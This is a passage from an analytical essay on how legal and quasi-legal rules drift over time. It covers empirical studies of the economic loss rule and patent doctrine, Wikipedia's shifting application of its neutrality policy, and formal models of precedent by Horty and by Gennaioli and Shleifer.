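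Niblett and colleagues found that the differences were not explained by region, economic growth, the way each state chooses its judges, or the judges' politics. They suggest that New York's strictness may reflect Cardozo's lasting prestige there. If so, it would be path dependence, because one judge's 1931 opinion about accountants would still be affecting disputes over leaking roofs. Their data cannot test this suggestion.

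### What a study in 1995 would have found

The three authors remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the courts were converging on the rule with its generally recognised exceptions. That earlier study would have had a quarter of a century of decisions and a statistically significant trend. Even if all its calculations had been correct, its conclusion would have been wrong within a decade.

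A rule can look settled for a while just because few cases arise each year. From 1986 on, the sample contains about 20 disputes a year. If courts made idiosyncratic exceptions at a steady rate of 10 per cent, about one year in eight would have none by chance, and about as many would have four or more. A researcher who looked at only two or three years could easily report that such exceptions had disappeared or doubled.

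A longer window fixes that problem but not the one the 1995 study would have had. Judges really were making fewer exceptions, but the trend did not show whether they would continue to do so. The decisions that had adopted idiosyncratic exceptions were still in the law reports, and a lawyer in another state could still cite them. To call a rule stable, one would want both a run of years in which judges had not gone back and some reason why they could not easily do so, such as a binding decision from a higher court.

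The same caution applies to the upturn, because the sample stops in 2005 and can't show whether the rise continued. The rise is also less certain for idiosyncratic exceptions than for exceptions in general. For idiosyncratic exceptions, it falls just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. When the researchers added 61 disputes in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found that it didn't fit the facts, the rise became significant at that level and the earlier fall was no longer significant.

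### Why judges made more exceptions

Part of the change came from how lawyers pleaded their cases. As the rule defeated more negligence claims, plaintiffs turned to claims it was less likely to bar, especially fraud and negligent misrepresentation. Courts had always been more willing to hear these, so generally recognised exceptions could become more common without any judge changing their mind. Anyone who measures drift by outcomes alone would mistake this for a change in the law.

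Inventive new arguments by lawyers don't explain the idiosyncratic exceptions. If they did, new exceptions should have appeared in the last ten years. Instead, courts adopted old ones that other courts had already considered and rejected.

The relative power of the parties seems to have had some influence. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.64 per cent of disputes between a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, and a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, compared with 7.43 per cent where both sides were strong. This suggests sympathy for the weaker party, but the rate was also 17.64 per cent when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, where sympathy should have lowered it. That second 17.64 per cent represents six of only 34 disputes. Niblett and colleagues say the evidence mildly supports the sympathy explanation, which seems about right.

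They also looked for the influence of a federal precedent that state courts were free to ignore. In *East River* (1986), a shipping case about faulty turbines in four supertankers, the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the economic loss rule. State courts that cited *East River* denied recovery in 76 per cent of disputes, compared with 63 per cent in later decisions that did not cite it. But exceptions had been falling for at least a decade before 1986, and the decision did not speed up the fall. Judges who had already decided to apply the rule may simply have cited the Supreme Court for support. The article's abstract lists federal precedent among the influences on the law, but its text says, more convincingly, that the data don't show a major influence.

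Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions less often as they gained experience. These exceptions were less common in states with more of these disputes, and courts made more of them in a state's first ten disputes than in later ones. But about three quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1997 came from states with at least ten disputes in the sample, so inexperienced courts were not the main source of the rise.

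### What the count leaves out

The search found only decisions that a database editor had tagged with the phrase "economic loss". It therefore missed many building disputes from the 1970s and 1980s that judges decided without naming the rule. Plaintiffs probably won those more often, so successful claims may have fallen more steeply than the curve shows. The early part of the curve also rests on few decisions, since only 83 of the 461 disputes came before *East River*.

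Efficiency is harder to assess. The argument for the strict rule is that an owner and a builder can agree in advance who will pay for bad windows, and know their business better than a judge does. But a second buyer of the house never negotiated with the builder, so letting that buyer sue is not obviously wasteful. "The Evolution of a Legal Rule" accepts that a flexible enough idea of efficiency could fit any set of decisions. Its stronger finding, that courts did not settle on any rule, does not depend on which rule is best.

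Failing to converge is also different from drifting. Judges made the economic loss rule, so there is no anchor text to measure drift against, and courts that adopted an exception generally announced it. Niblett and colleagues acknowledge that each state may also have settled on a different rule, which would leave national law divided but stable.

The method can detect courts choosing different exceptions, but it would miss the gradual widening of a single exception, which is closer to what happened to makers' liability between 1882 and 1909. Suppose that one court lets an owner sue because rain has ruined the furniture, the next because it has ruined carpets that the builder supplied, and a third because it has stained the wall around the window. The exception for other property would then cover much of what the rule used to exclude, but the count would show three uses of a generally recognised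 exception and no change in the law. The researchers knew that states applied this exception differently, but put all its uses in one group for simplicity.

### Agreement on the rule, disagreement on the details

Levmore (2019) offers a reason to expect divided results like these in *Convergence and then Downstream Divergence in Torts and other Law*. He argues that legal systems converge where a rule is efficient and matches a widely shared sense of right and wrong. He expects them to diverge where several rules would work about equally well, or where efficiency and moral feeling conflict.

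All legal systems discourage careless injury, but some require payment only from people who were careless, while others also require it from people who were not. Most people think a bystander should save a stranger's life when it is safe, but scholars disagree about whether making this a legal duty would do more good than harm. France can imprison a bystander who fails to help, while most American states impose no duty to help.

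The economic loss rule fits this account reasonably well. Courts applied it, with only the generally recognised exceptions, in about 88 per cent of the disputes. In many of the remaining 12 per cent, the economic case for relying on contracts conflicted with sympathy for a plaintiff who had no contract.

Levmore uses "upstream" for laws that are more fundamental, which need not be earlier, so the convergence and divergence in his title do not correspond to the two halves of the U-shaped curve. He concedes that the title can mislead. His theory helps to explain why Utah and Colorado disagree, but not why courts across the country became stricter for twenty years and then more lenient. The theory is also easy to fit to known results, since someone has to decide which sentiments are shared and which rules are efficient. He acknowledges that objection and limits his main claim to torts.

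Levmore doubts that experience will lead courts to agree on the details, because the finer the detail, the harder it is to gather evidence about which version works better. The construction cases partly support him. Busy courts made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, but they never stopped making them.

### Other counts of changing doctrine

Even within one state, judges can disagree with much of their own case law. In *Tracking inconsistent judicial behavior*, Niblett (2013) studied 174 decisions of the California Court of Appeal on whether to enforce an arbitration clause as written. He compared the facts and result of each case with those of every relevant precedent and found that a typical decision was inconsistent with about a quarter of them. Inconsistency was much more common when the judges in the two cases had opposing political views. Politics explained nothing in the construction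 study, but that study gave each state's highest court a single political score, which would hide differences between panels. Some apparent changes in the law over time may be due to differences in which judges heard the cases.

*When Common Law Ages* (2024), one of the much larger studies that use citations, reports that over two centuries American courts have become more inclined to follow established legal paths, although a few powerful courts, especially the Supreme Court, can still redirect the law. The rise in exceptions after 1995 can fit this finding, because a judge who applies an old exception is also following an established path. The courts that departed from the economic loss rule had precedents for doing so.

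Ukrainian courts apply written codes, so their citations are closer to a record of how judges use an anchor text. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) draws on 396 million of them. For each article of the codes, it takes 50 passages a year citing that article, represents their meaning numerically, and measures how far the average moved between 2012 and 2024. The average shift was 4.3 per cent, and civil procedure moved twice as fast as criminal law. This shows that judges came to cite the articles in somewhat different contexts, but new kinds of dispute or amendments to the codes could have caused the shift without any change in how judges read them.

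American copyright law shows more clearly how judges add to a statute. The Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether someone may copy a work without permission, which lawyers call fair use. None of them mentions whether the copy is "transformative", an idea Judge Pierre Leval introduced in 1990. *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law*, which covers decisions up to the start of 2017, finds the idea in 90 per cent of recent fair use decisions, so a test from outside the statute's list spread to most new decisions in less than thirty years. When courts decided a case and held that the use was transformative, they found fair use 94 per cent of the time. That doesn't prove that the new test controlled the results, because some judges may have decided for the copier first and chosen the label afterwards.

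The clearest example of unannounced change comes from patents. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a patent can cover a product that differs only slightly from what its words describe. In *Festo*, which alarmed the patent profession, the courts sharply restricted the doctrine in 2000 and partly restored it in 2002. *The (unnoticed) demise of the doctrine of equivalents*, by Allison and Mark Lemley, examined every reported decision from periods before, between and after the two rulings. The rulings had hardly affected who won. Patent owners were already losing most of these claims in the late 1990s.

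To find out when the decline began, the study added decisions from 1993 to 1995 and found that the doctrine had not yet declined in those years. The likely cause was a 1996 Supreme Court decision about procedure, after which judges increasingly interpreted patents before trial. A judge who had just ruled that a product fell outside a patent's words had little reason to send the question of equivalents to a jury. The ruling did not announce any change to the doctrine, and lawyers were arguing over *Festo* while the doctrine declined for another reason.

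Changes in the kinds of claims people brought could also have produced these results. According to notes by Tushnet (2006) on a talk about the study, the number of cases filed did not change, and most had been pending for some time when the *Festo* rulings were issued. The decline may not have been permanent. A later study by a Professor Lim, as summarised by C-IP2, a research centre at George Mason University, found that patent owners had recently done better in disputes over several of the rules that limit the doctrine.

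## Wikipedia's neutrality rule as its editors applied it

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that anybody can edit, keeps a public log of almost every edit and comment. Researchers can therefore follow nearly everyone who took part in applying its rules, which is rarely possible when they study whether the law changed because the judges changed. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson (2023) used those logs to explain why Wikipedia became much harsher on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories while its central rule still required neutrality. The people applying the rule were volunteers, and in that respect they resemble the workers who label examples for AI systems under written principles more than they resemble judges.

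### The rule and how editors settle disputes

Editors call the rule "neutral point of view". *Mind Your POV* (2018) quotes wording that requires articles to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Under the policy, the rule is non-negotiable and editors cannot override it by consensus, but in practice they decide by consensus what it means.

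The rule is often easy to apply. *Mind Your POV* describes an editor who replaced "dictated" with "overseen" because "dictated" suggested a point of view. In harder cases, editors must decide which views count as significant and which sources count as reliable. An article on homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine, could report what its advocates and critics say, or it could state outright that homeopathy is a pseudoscience, since the best sources agree that it is.

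When one editor changes an article and another undoes the change, the earlier version normally stays until they agree on the article's discussion page. If they can't agree, they can ask a wider group of editors on a noticeboard. Consensus usually requires about two thirds of the votes, according to Steinsson, and voters should show that they know Wikipedia's rules and precedents. Editors who keep fighting may have to answer to the site's roughly 1,000 administrators or its Arbitration Committee of 13 to 18 elected members. Both mainly punish bad behaviour and leave article content to other editors.

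These decisions are less binding than a court's, since editors may vote again on any rule or article. They still have lasting effects, most visibly on sources. The Signpost, Wikipedia's internal newspaper, describes a page called "Perennial sources" that summarises what editors have agreed about frequently discussed publications. Someone who wants to cite one of them can look up the earlier decision, much as a lawyer looks up a case.

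### What happened to 63 articles

Steinsson picked 63 articles on subjects that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, in fields including health, climate, race and religion. He read the opening section of each article as it stood at the end of each year, from 2001 to June 2020, and put each version in one of five categories.

An article in the mildest category, "fringe normalization", presents the fringe view without criticism. A "teach the controversy" article describes a live dispute between two sides. A "false balance" article stresses the evidence against the view but gives supporters room to reply. Under "identification of the fringe view", an article invokes something like a scientific consensus but still leaves supporters some space. An article in the harshest category, "proactive fringe-busting", states as fact that the view is wrong.

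The homeopathy article passed through four of these. The table's wording comes mainly from Ijaz's summary of the research, *How Conflicts and Population Loss Led to the Rise of English Wikipedia's Credibility*, and its categories come from a blog post, Skepchick's *Study*. The last column adds new rules that Steinsson dates to each period, and the "undue weight" wording, which the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026) dates to August 2005.

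| Period | How the article described homeopathy | Category | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | A "controversial system of alternative medicine" | Teach the controversy | "Undue weight" wording and a guideline on reliable sources (2005) |
| 2006–2013 | "Regarded as pseudoscience" | False balance | Guidelines on fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008) |
| 2013–2015 | "Considered a pseudoscience" by the scientific community | Identification of the fringe view | None listed |
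| From 2015 | "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" | Proactive fringe-busting | Bans on particular sources (from 2017) |

None of the 63 articles became friendlier to the fringe view, and articles created later tended to start in the harsher categories.

The choice of subjects may partly explain this result. An idea that editors once dismissed but came to respect would probably not appear on a list of fringe subjects drawn up years later. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) also contrasts the result with older work by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu. They found in 2012 that Wikipedia's coverage of American politics was moving from left to right, mainly because editors were creating new articles with a pro-Republican slant. In a later paper, they found that most articles changed only slightly from their initial slant. The trend among the 63 articles may therefore not hold for Wikipedia as a whole.

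### How much the written rules changed

Some of the change happened in the rules themselves. Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were to assert facts, including facts about people's opinions, but not the opinions themselves. Larry Sanger, the co-founder who drafted the rule, wrote in January 2002 that Wikipedia should "fairly represent all sides" of a dispute. He says this meant that readers should not be able to tell which side an article's authors were on.

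The 2005 wording on undue weight qualified this by discouraging editors from giving discredited ideas too much room. Under the policy that Wikipedia (2009) published, editors still had to set out the facts behind competing opinions "without implying that any one of the opinions is correct". A later wording let editors state uncontested facts without attributing them to anyone, and warned against giving a false impression of parity between views. The three guidelines in the table changed the rules further. This change was closer to legislation than to drift, because although editors from the winning camp helped to write the guidelines, they did so through Wikipedia's ordinary public process, where anyone could see the change and object to it.

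A reader applying only the 2002 text would probably delete "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience". Under the later text, the reader could keep the sentence, but only after deciding that homeopaths' objections don't make it contested. The rule about uncontested facts doesn't specify whose objections count. Editors decided that over years of disputes about particular articles, and most of the drift seems to lie in those decisions. The last two changes to the homeopathy article came at least five years after the medical sources guideline, so the guideline's adoption alone can't explain their timing.

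Part of the older reading remained in the written rules. Wikipedia's NPOV dispute help page says that stating a fact boldly doesn't make an article neutral.

### How one camp came to dominate

Steinsson divides the editors who fought over these articles into two camps. The "anti-fringe" editors wanted to rely on academic studies and leading newspapers and to state their findings as fact. The "pro-fringe" editors wanted to use a wider range of sources and to attribute every contested claim to its source. On the homeopathy page, for example, they tried to present sceptical studies as opinions and to include replies from homeopathic organisations.

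The anti-fringe camp won several early disputes. In arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, the arbitrators largely backed some of its views and punished mostly pro-fringe editors, but also a few on the other side. These victories made later ones easier. Anti-fringe editors who stayed gained experience with Wikipedia's complicated procedures, and some became administrators, which generally requires the support of 75 per cent of voters. Their numbers also helped, because several editors can take turns undoing a lone opponent's changes, while the opponent risks punishment for repeatedly restoring them.

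Decisions about sources added to the advantage. Suppose the *New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees. Editors once would have reported both views. After they judged the *Times* reliable and the *Post* unreliable, they could state in Wikipedia's own words that it was a conspiracy theory. In 2017 they voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, and over the next four years they did the same with 38 other sources.

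Some pro-fringe editors kept fighting until administrators banned them, some left or edited less, and others adapted to the new reading.

The evidence for this comes partly from discussion pages and disciplinary records. Disciplinary records will tend to exaggerate how many editors Wikipedia removed, because anyone who looks there for pro-fringe editors will find many who were disciplined. Steinsson's better source is a sample of hotly contested votes on how the neutrality rule applied to fringe subjects. He grouped the voters by how they voted and checked whether they were still active. The pro-fringe voters had left at a higher rate, and many of those who left had been very active editors, unlike many of the anti-fringe voters who left.

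The Signpost complains that the published data don't show which editors he put in which camp, so other researchers can't easily check how he sorted them. It also objects that the definitions mix science with politics, because conservatism counts towards the pro-fringe camp and liberalism towards the other. A conservative who accepts mainstream medicine doesn't fit well in either camp.

### Past decisions or departing editors

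In this account, drift occurred because editors relied on the results of past disputes, as judges rely on precedent, and because the group of people interpreting the rule changed. The second cause has better support.

Before 2017, editors had discussed banning some of these publications without agreeing to do it. If past outcomes had mattered most, those failed attempts should have protected the sources, but editors later voted to ban them. Steinsson attributes the change to the departure of editors who used to block such proposals. He adds that many members of both camps voted in much the same way for years, which suggests that the old decisions had done little to change their views.

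Departures have an especially large effect under a two-thirds requirement. Suppose 100 editors vote on banning a newspaper, and the proposal fails with 60 in favour and 40 against. If ten opponents then leave and the rest vote again, the ban passes with exactly two thirds, 60 out of 90, although nobody has changed their mind.

Past outcomes did matter to the editors who adapted. Some pro-fringe editors began to insist that when the *New York Times* criticised a left-leaning politician, Wikipedia should state the criticism as fact. They used their opponents' reading of the rule for their own ends and so strengthened it, rather as Bartlett applied the poison case to an exploding siphon. But Steinsson doesn't count how often editors cited earlier decisions, so we can't tell how many votes this reasoning changed.

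It is also uncertain whether losing disputes drove editors away. Some who retired complained of bias and said it was pointless to go on, but they also complained of hostility. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, examined 57 million comments in six languages and estimated that toxic comments reduced editors' activity by between half a day and two days. Losing an argument and receiving abuse often go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing pro-fringe editors who lost their disputes with others who won theirs would help.

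### Other explanations

Steinsson argues against the explanation that Wikipedia followed changes in its sources, because news and research did not all move in one direction on these subjects. The homeopathy article supports him. Skepchick recounts that in 2006 editors added a quotation from a 1998 medical review calling homeopathy "quackery at worst", and that review was already three years old when the article first appeared. Changes in sources may still explain what happened on other subjects, and Steinsson accepts that coverage of climate change, for example, did change.

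Outside pressure is a weaker explanation. Donald Trump's election, the Brexit vote and the alarm over fake news all came in 2016, after most of the changes to the homeopathy article. And the *Daily Mail* was a long-established newspaper, not one of the new fake news sites.

New editors with more scientific training could also have shifted the consensus. Steinsson doubts this, because experienced editors either teach newcomers the accepted reading or drive them out, and many of the earliest editors already had advanced degrees. *Evolution of Privacy Loss in Wikipedia* (2015) reports that fewer new editors joined after 2007, but that the number of active editors who said they had a PhD kept growing until early 2010, well after the general peak. Growing expertise may have contributed to the earlier changes, but it probably contributed little to those of 2015 and 2017.

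If so many early editors were scientists, the anti-fringe camp may have been likely to win whatever order the disputes came in. Steinsson thinks the outcome was far from inevitable, and points out that the Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules but has lent credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric and false history. This comparison shows that the rules don't determine the result, but it is poor evidence that early disputes did, because the Croatian site also began with different editors.

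### Whether Wikipedia improved

Steinsson says the change turned Wikipedia from a dubious source into an increasingly reliable one. His categories measure how firmly an article rejects a view, and firmer rejection makes an article more accurate only when the view is wrong. The improvement is fairly clear for homeopathy. Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, was relaxed about such changes and said in 2006 that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

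The political articles are harder to judge. The Critic, a British magazine, counts 16 right-leaning publications among the banned sources and argues that articles will lean towards whichever side keeps its sources. The count alone doesn't show that the bans are unfair, since those publications may have been less reliable. But if most editors on one side have left Wikipedia, fewer people remain who would notice a publication that had been wrongly classified.

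It can also seem healthy for editors to leave. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that articles become more moderate as they receive more edits, partly because the most biased contributors drop out. It also reports that groups with more varied political views produce better articles, so articles would presumably suffer if too many dissenters left, as well as if too few did.

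The community banned Sanger in June 2026, as The Signpost (2026) reported. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, the offence was canvassing, or recruiting people to sway a discussion. Sanger said he had been trying to bring in "an intellectually diverse group of thinkers and editors". If Steinsson is right, recruiting people was a more promising way to restore the old reading of the rule than arguing about its wording, although he would also expect experienced editors to be good at stopping it.

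## Two formal models of judges bound by earlier cases

Steinsson couldn't fully separate the effect of past decisions on Wikipedia from the effect of editors leaving, because both happened in the same years. A mathematical model avoids this problem because its builder can change the judges and the order of their cases separately, but the judges are imaginary and much simpler than real ones.

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, worked out what it means logically for one decision to bind another. His models show how the order of cases can decide who wins. The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer asked whether biased judges who have to respect one another's precedents make the law better or worse over time.

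### When a precedent forces a result

In his book, Horty (2025) examines how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them free to deal with new situations. He models a case as a list of factors, each of which favours one side.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with trade secret disputes. Three factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the defendant bribed an employee, or the plaintiff took security measures. Three favour the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, anyone could reverse-engineer the product, or the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

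In Horty's result model, a precedent binds any later case that is at least as strong for the side that won, a form of reasoning lawyers call a fortiori. A later case is at least as strong if it has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no new factor that favours the loser.

Suppose a plaintiff who had taken security measures proved deceit and won, even though the plaintiff had disclosed the information and it was available elsewhere. A second plaintiff can also show deceit and security measures, and the only factor favoring the defendant is that the information was available elsewhere. The second plaintiff must win. If the second defendant can also show that the product was easy to reverse-engineer, that is a new factor in the defendant's favor, so the judge may distinguish the precedent and decide either way.

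Six factors can combine in 64 ways. This precedent settles eight of these combinations, including its own, and leaves 56 open, so the judges' own views matter a great deal at first.

The result model also removes one source of drift. In the earlier chain of cases with ten features, each case resembled its neighbour, but the last had nothing in common with the first. Under the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case that is at least as strong for the winning side. So if the first decision forces the second and the second forces the third, the first had already forced the third. The law therefore changes only when judges decide cases that precedent leaves open.

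### The same two judges in the opposite order

Suppose two trade secret cases are headed to court. In case X, one factor favors the plaintiff, because the defendant bribed an employee. Two favor the defendant, because the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. Case Y is the same except that the plaintiff disclosed nothing, so only one factor favors the defendant. A judge who leans towards plaintiffs will hear X, and a judge who leans towards defendants will hear Y.

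If X comes first, its judge finds for the plaintiff. Y has the same factor for the plaintiff and fewer against, so Y's judge must also find for the plaintiff, despite leaning toward the defendant. If Y comes first, its judge finds for the defendant. X has every factor that favoured the defendant in Y, plus one more, so X's judge must also find for the defendant. The order of the cases therefore determines whether the plaintiffs win both or lose both, even though the judges and cases are the same.

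Without precedent, the plaintiff would win X and lose Y, which is hard to defend because Y is the stronger claim. The duty to follow precedent removes this contradiction whichever case is decided first. Someone who looked only at the two final decisions would find them consistent and couldn't tell that the opposite rule had been just as likely.

The order matters here only because the judge hearing X, the plaintiff's weaker case, leans toward the plaintiff, and the judge hearing Y, the stronger one, leans toward the defendant. If the judges swapped cases, the plaintiff would win Y and lose X in either order, because neither decision would force the other. If both judges leaned the same way, one side would win both cases in either order. So if each case is randomly assigned a judge who is equally likely to lean either way, the order changes the result in one of the four combinations. But with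 many cases, each free decision restricts later judges, and there are many more chances for the order to matter.

### Naming the reason

Horty's reason model differs by using what judges write as well as who wins. The judge names some of the factors on the winning side as the reason for the decision, and the precedent means that those factors outweigh all the factors on the losing side.

Suppose the judge in the deceit case had mentioned only the deceit, not the security measures. A later plaintiff who had taken no security measures would also have to win, provided there was no new factor for the defendant. The precedent would settle 16 of the 64 combinations instead of eight. A judge who gives fewer reasons therefore constrains later judges in more cases.

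Later judges can still distinguish the case, but only by citing a reason that wasn't outweighed in it. If the product was also easy to reverse-engineer, a judge may find for the defendant on that ground, but not on the ground that the information was available elsewhere, because deceit outweighed that reason in the precedent.

Lawyers more often say that a later court may narrow an earlier rule if the narrowed rule would still give the earlier results. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that this account and the reason model are equivalent. He prefers the reason model because he thinks of courts as jointly building a ranking of reasons, one case at a time. This idea is attractive, but the order example casts doubt on how joint the ranking is, because whichever judge went first decided alone how bribery ranked against availability.

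The reason model also allows a kind of drift that the result model rules out. Suppose the next plaintiff can show both deceit and bribery, and availability elsewhere is the only factor for the defendant. The precedent on deceit requires a decision for the plaintiff. But the judge may give bribery as the only reason, and bribery then outweighs availability in every later case, although no earlier decision required this. Because precedent already required the result, the new reason might easily go unnoticed. The reasons for baseball's exemption changed in a similar way while the clubs kept winning.

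Both models start from a consistent set of decisions, which real courts may not have, as Niblett's study of Californian arbitration cases showed. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case and then loses a stronger one. A third case can then be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the judge has to decide it both ways.

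Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, deal with such conflicts by adding dates and the ranks of courts. They first discard precedents that were overruled by a court entitled to do so, and those whose judges overlooked a binding decision, then choose among the rest by rank and date. The tie-break affects path dependence, because if newer decisions prevail over older ones of equal rank, the last judge gains some of the power that the first judge has in the order example.

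### A dog, a leash and two judges

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) gave the last judge more power in a different way. They imagined a dispute in which an unleashed dog bites someone and a court must decide whether the owner was negligent. They wanted to test the efficiency hypothesis, the claim that judge-made law tends towards rules that minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions.

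Two facts matter in their model. The dog's aggressiveness ranges from 0 (a golden retriever) to 1 (a pit bull), and the crowding of the place ranges from 0 (a forest) to 1 (a playground). All combinations are equally likely. A leash is worth its cost when the two numbers add up to at least 1, so an ideal court would hold the owner liable in exactly those cases.

The first case raises only the dog's aggressiveness, so the first judge sets a threshold A and makes owners liable for dogs at or above it. With A at 0.5, the rule wrongly excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a playground and wrongly punishes the owner of a fairly aggressive dog in a forest. Each kind of mistake covers an eighth of all encounters, so the total error is 0.25.

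Later, a second judge hears a case in which somebody raises crowding. This judge has to keep A but may distinguish the precedent by adding two thresholds. If the dog's aggression is below A, the owner is liable only when crowding is at least D0. If it is A or higher, the owner is liable only when crowding is at least D1.

Where the judge puts them depends on B, the threshold on aggressiveness that he would have chosen if he had gone first:

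D0 = 1 − A(1 − B)

D1 = B(1 − A)

A judge who dislikes both mistakes equally has a B of 0.5. If B is 0.8, the judge regards wrongly holding an owner liable as four times as bad as wrongly excusing one.

With A at 0.5 and B at 0.8, D0 is 0.9 and D1 is 0.4. Owners of gentle dogs now have to pay only if the place was very crowded, and owners of aggressive dogs don't have to pay if it was fairly empty. The total error falls from 0.25 to 0.17, but 0.16 of the remaining error comes from wrongly excusing owners and 0.01 from wrongly holding them liable. The ratio of the first kind of error to the second rises from 1:1 to 16:1.

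| First judge's A | Second judge's B | Owners wrongly excused | Owners wrongly held liable | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No second judge | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | No second judge | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.17 |

The law has become more precise, but bite victims are worse off. Courts now wrongly turn them away in 16 per cent of encounters, compared with 12.5 per cent under the cruder rule. Because victims lose, owners gain more than the net benefit of the extra precision.

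The third and fifth rows have the same two judges in opposite orders. The total error is 0.17 either way, but the ratio is 16:1 if the judge who favours owners goes second and 1:1 if he goes first. This is true in general. The total error after the second decision is

½ × [A² + (1 − A)²] × [B² + (1 − B)²]

and swapping A and B leaves it unchanged. The ratio of owners wrongly excused to owners wrongly held liable is B² to (1 − B)², in which A does not appear at all. So both judges affect how many mistakes the law makes, but the last judge alone determines whom the mistakes favour.

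### How much the first precedent restrains the second judge

A moderate precedent restrains an extreme judge. Suppose the second judge favours owners as much as possible, with B at 1. If A is 0.5, this judge excuses nearly all owners of gentle dogs but still makes owners of aggressive dogs pay in the more crowded half of places. The judge could abolish liability by setting both thresholds at 1, but that would excuse owners who plainly should pay, without protecting any more owners from wrongful liability.

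This restraint depends on Gennaioli and Shleifer's explicit assumption that judges dislike every mistake but dislike some more than others. A judge who only wanted owners to win would have no reason for such restraint. And if the first judge was an extremist who made every owner liable, the precedent contains no information worth keeping. A second judge at the opposite extreme would then set both thresholds at 1, reversing the law without saying that he had overruled anything.

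Many lawyers would say that this is no longer distinguishing, because a court that distinguishes a precedent isn't supposed to imply that the earlier case was wrong. The dog-bite model can't enforce that limit because it includes no record of where the first bite happened. Horty's approach suggests how to add it. Suppose the first dog had an aggressiveness of 0.8 and bit someone in a place with a crowding of 0.3, and the court held the owner liable. With D1 at 0.4, the new rule would excuse that owner. To preserve the first result, the judge with a B of 0.8 can set D1 no higher than 0.3.

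The total error then falls a little further, to 0.15, and the ratio of the two mistakes is 5:1 instead of 16:1. With one recorded case, the last judge has much less power over the balance between the two mistakes. The constraint works this well only because the recorded case is fairly close to the line and was decided correctly. A case about a dog at 0.9 on a playground would not have constrained this judge at all, and a mistaken first decision could have made the later rule worse.

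### The Cardozo theorem

Cardozo wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". Gennaioli and Shleifer named their main result, the Cardozo theorem, after him. The theorem is that distinguishing earlier cases improves the law on average, however biased the judges are, as long as it takes them little enough effort.

Suppose that half of all judges would choose a threshold of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and that the two kinds of mistake count equally. The total error is 0.34 after the first judge rules and falls to about 0.23 after the second, whichever type of judge goes first or second. The second judge is equally likely to push the law towards owners or towards victims, so the biases cancel over all possible pairs of judges, leaving only the gain from taking crowding into account.

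The biases cancel only in the average over many possible histories. If fifty states each went through this process, about 25 would end up with 16 owners wrongly excused for each one wrongly held liable, and about 25 with the reverse. No state would have balanced law, and a victim in a state that excuses too many owners would not be helped by the opposite bias elsewhere. Gennaioli and Shleifer accept that judges' biases do not balance out in the ratio of mistakes, because the last judge sets that ratio freely.

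The biases cannot cancel even on average unless the biased judges are equally divided. If every judge preferred 0.8, the total error would still fall from 0.34 to 0.23, but the ratio would be 16:1 everywhere.

The theorem also depends on drawing the second judge from the same population as the first. Suppose bites are so serious that wrongly excusing an owner counts as five times the loss of wrongly holding one liable. A moderate judge sets A at 0.5, the government then appoints judges who favour owners, and one of them, with a B of 0.8, distinguishes the precedent. The loss rises from 0.75 to 0.81, even though the law has become more precise. A shift in who decides, like the one at Wikipedia, could therefore stop the theorem from holding even if every decider disliked mistakes.

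The theorem also requires that the new fact matter to the dispute. Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that even judges free to use irrelevant facts would prefer relevant ones, which serve their bias equally well and also prevent mistakes. That seems optimistic. When the Supreme Court separated football from baseball, it relied on the existence of the earlier baseball ruling, which was not useful information about either sport. The theorem therefore applies to judges, or to people labelling examples for AI systems, only if they add relevant information when they distinguish a new case from earlier ones.

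### Why some disagreement helps

To distinguish a precedent, a judge has to examine more facts, write more, persuade colleagues and risk criticism. In the model, he does it only if the benefit to him outweighs this burden, which the model treats as fixed. He benefits by replacing his predecessor's bias with his own and by making fewer mistakes.

With A at 0.5, the judge whose B is 0.8 would act at any cost up to 0.085. A judge whose B is 0.5 agrees with the precedent and has only the second benefit, so he would act only at a cost up to 0.0625. If the cost is 0.07, the judge who agrees leaves the rule alone and the total error stays at 0.25, while the judge who disagrees rewrites it for partly selfish reasons and reduces the error to 0.17.

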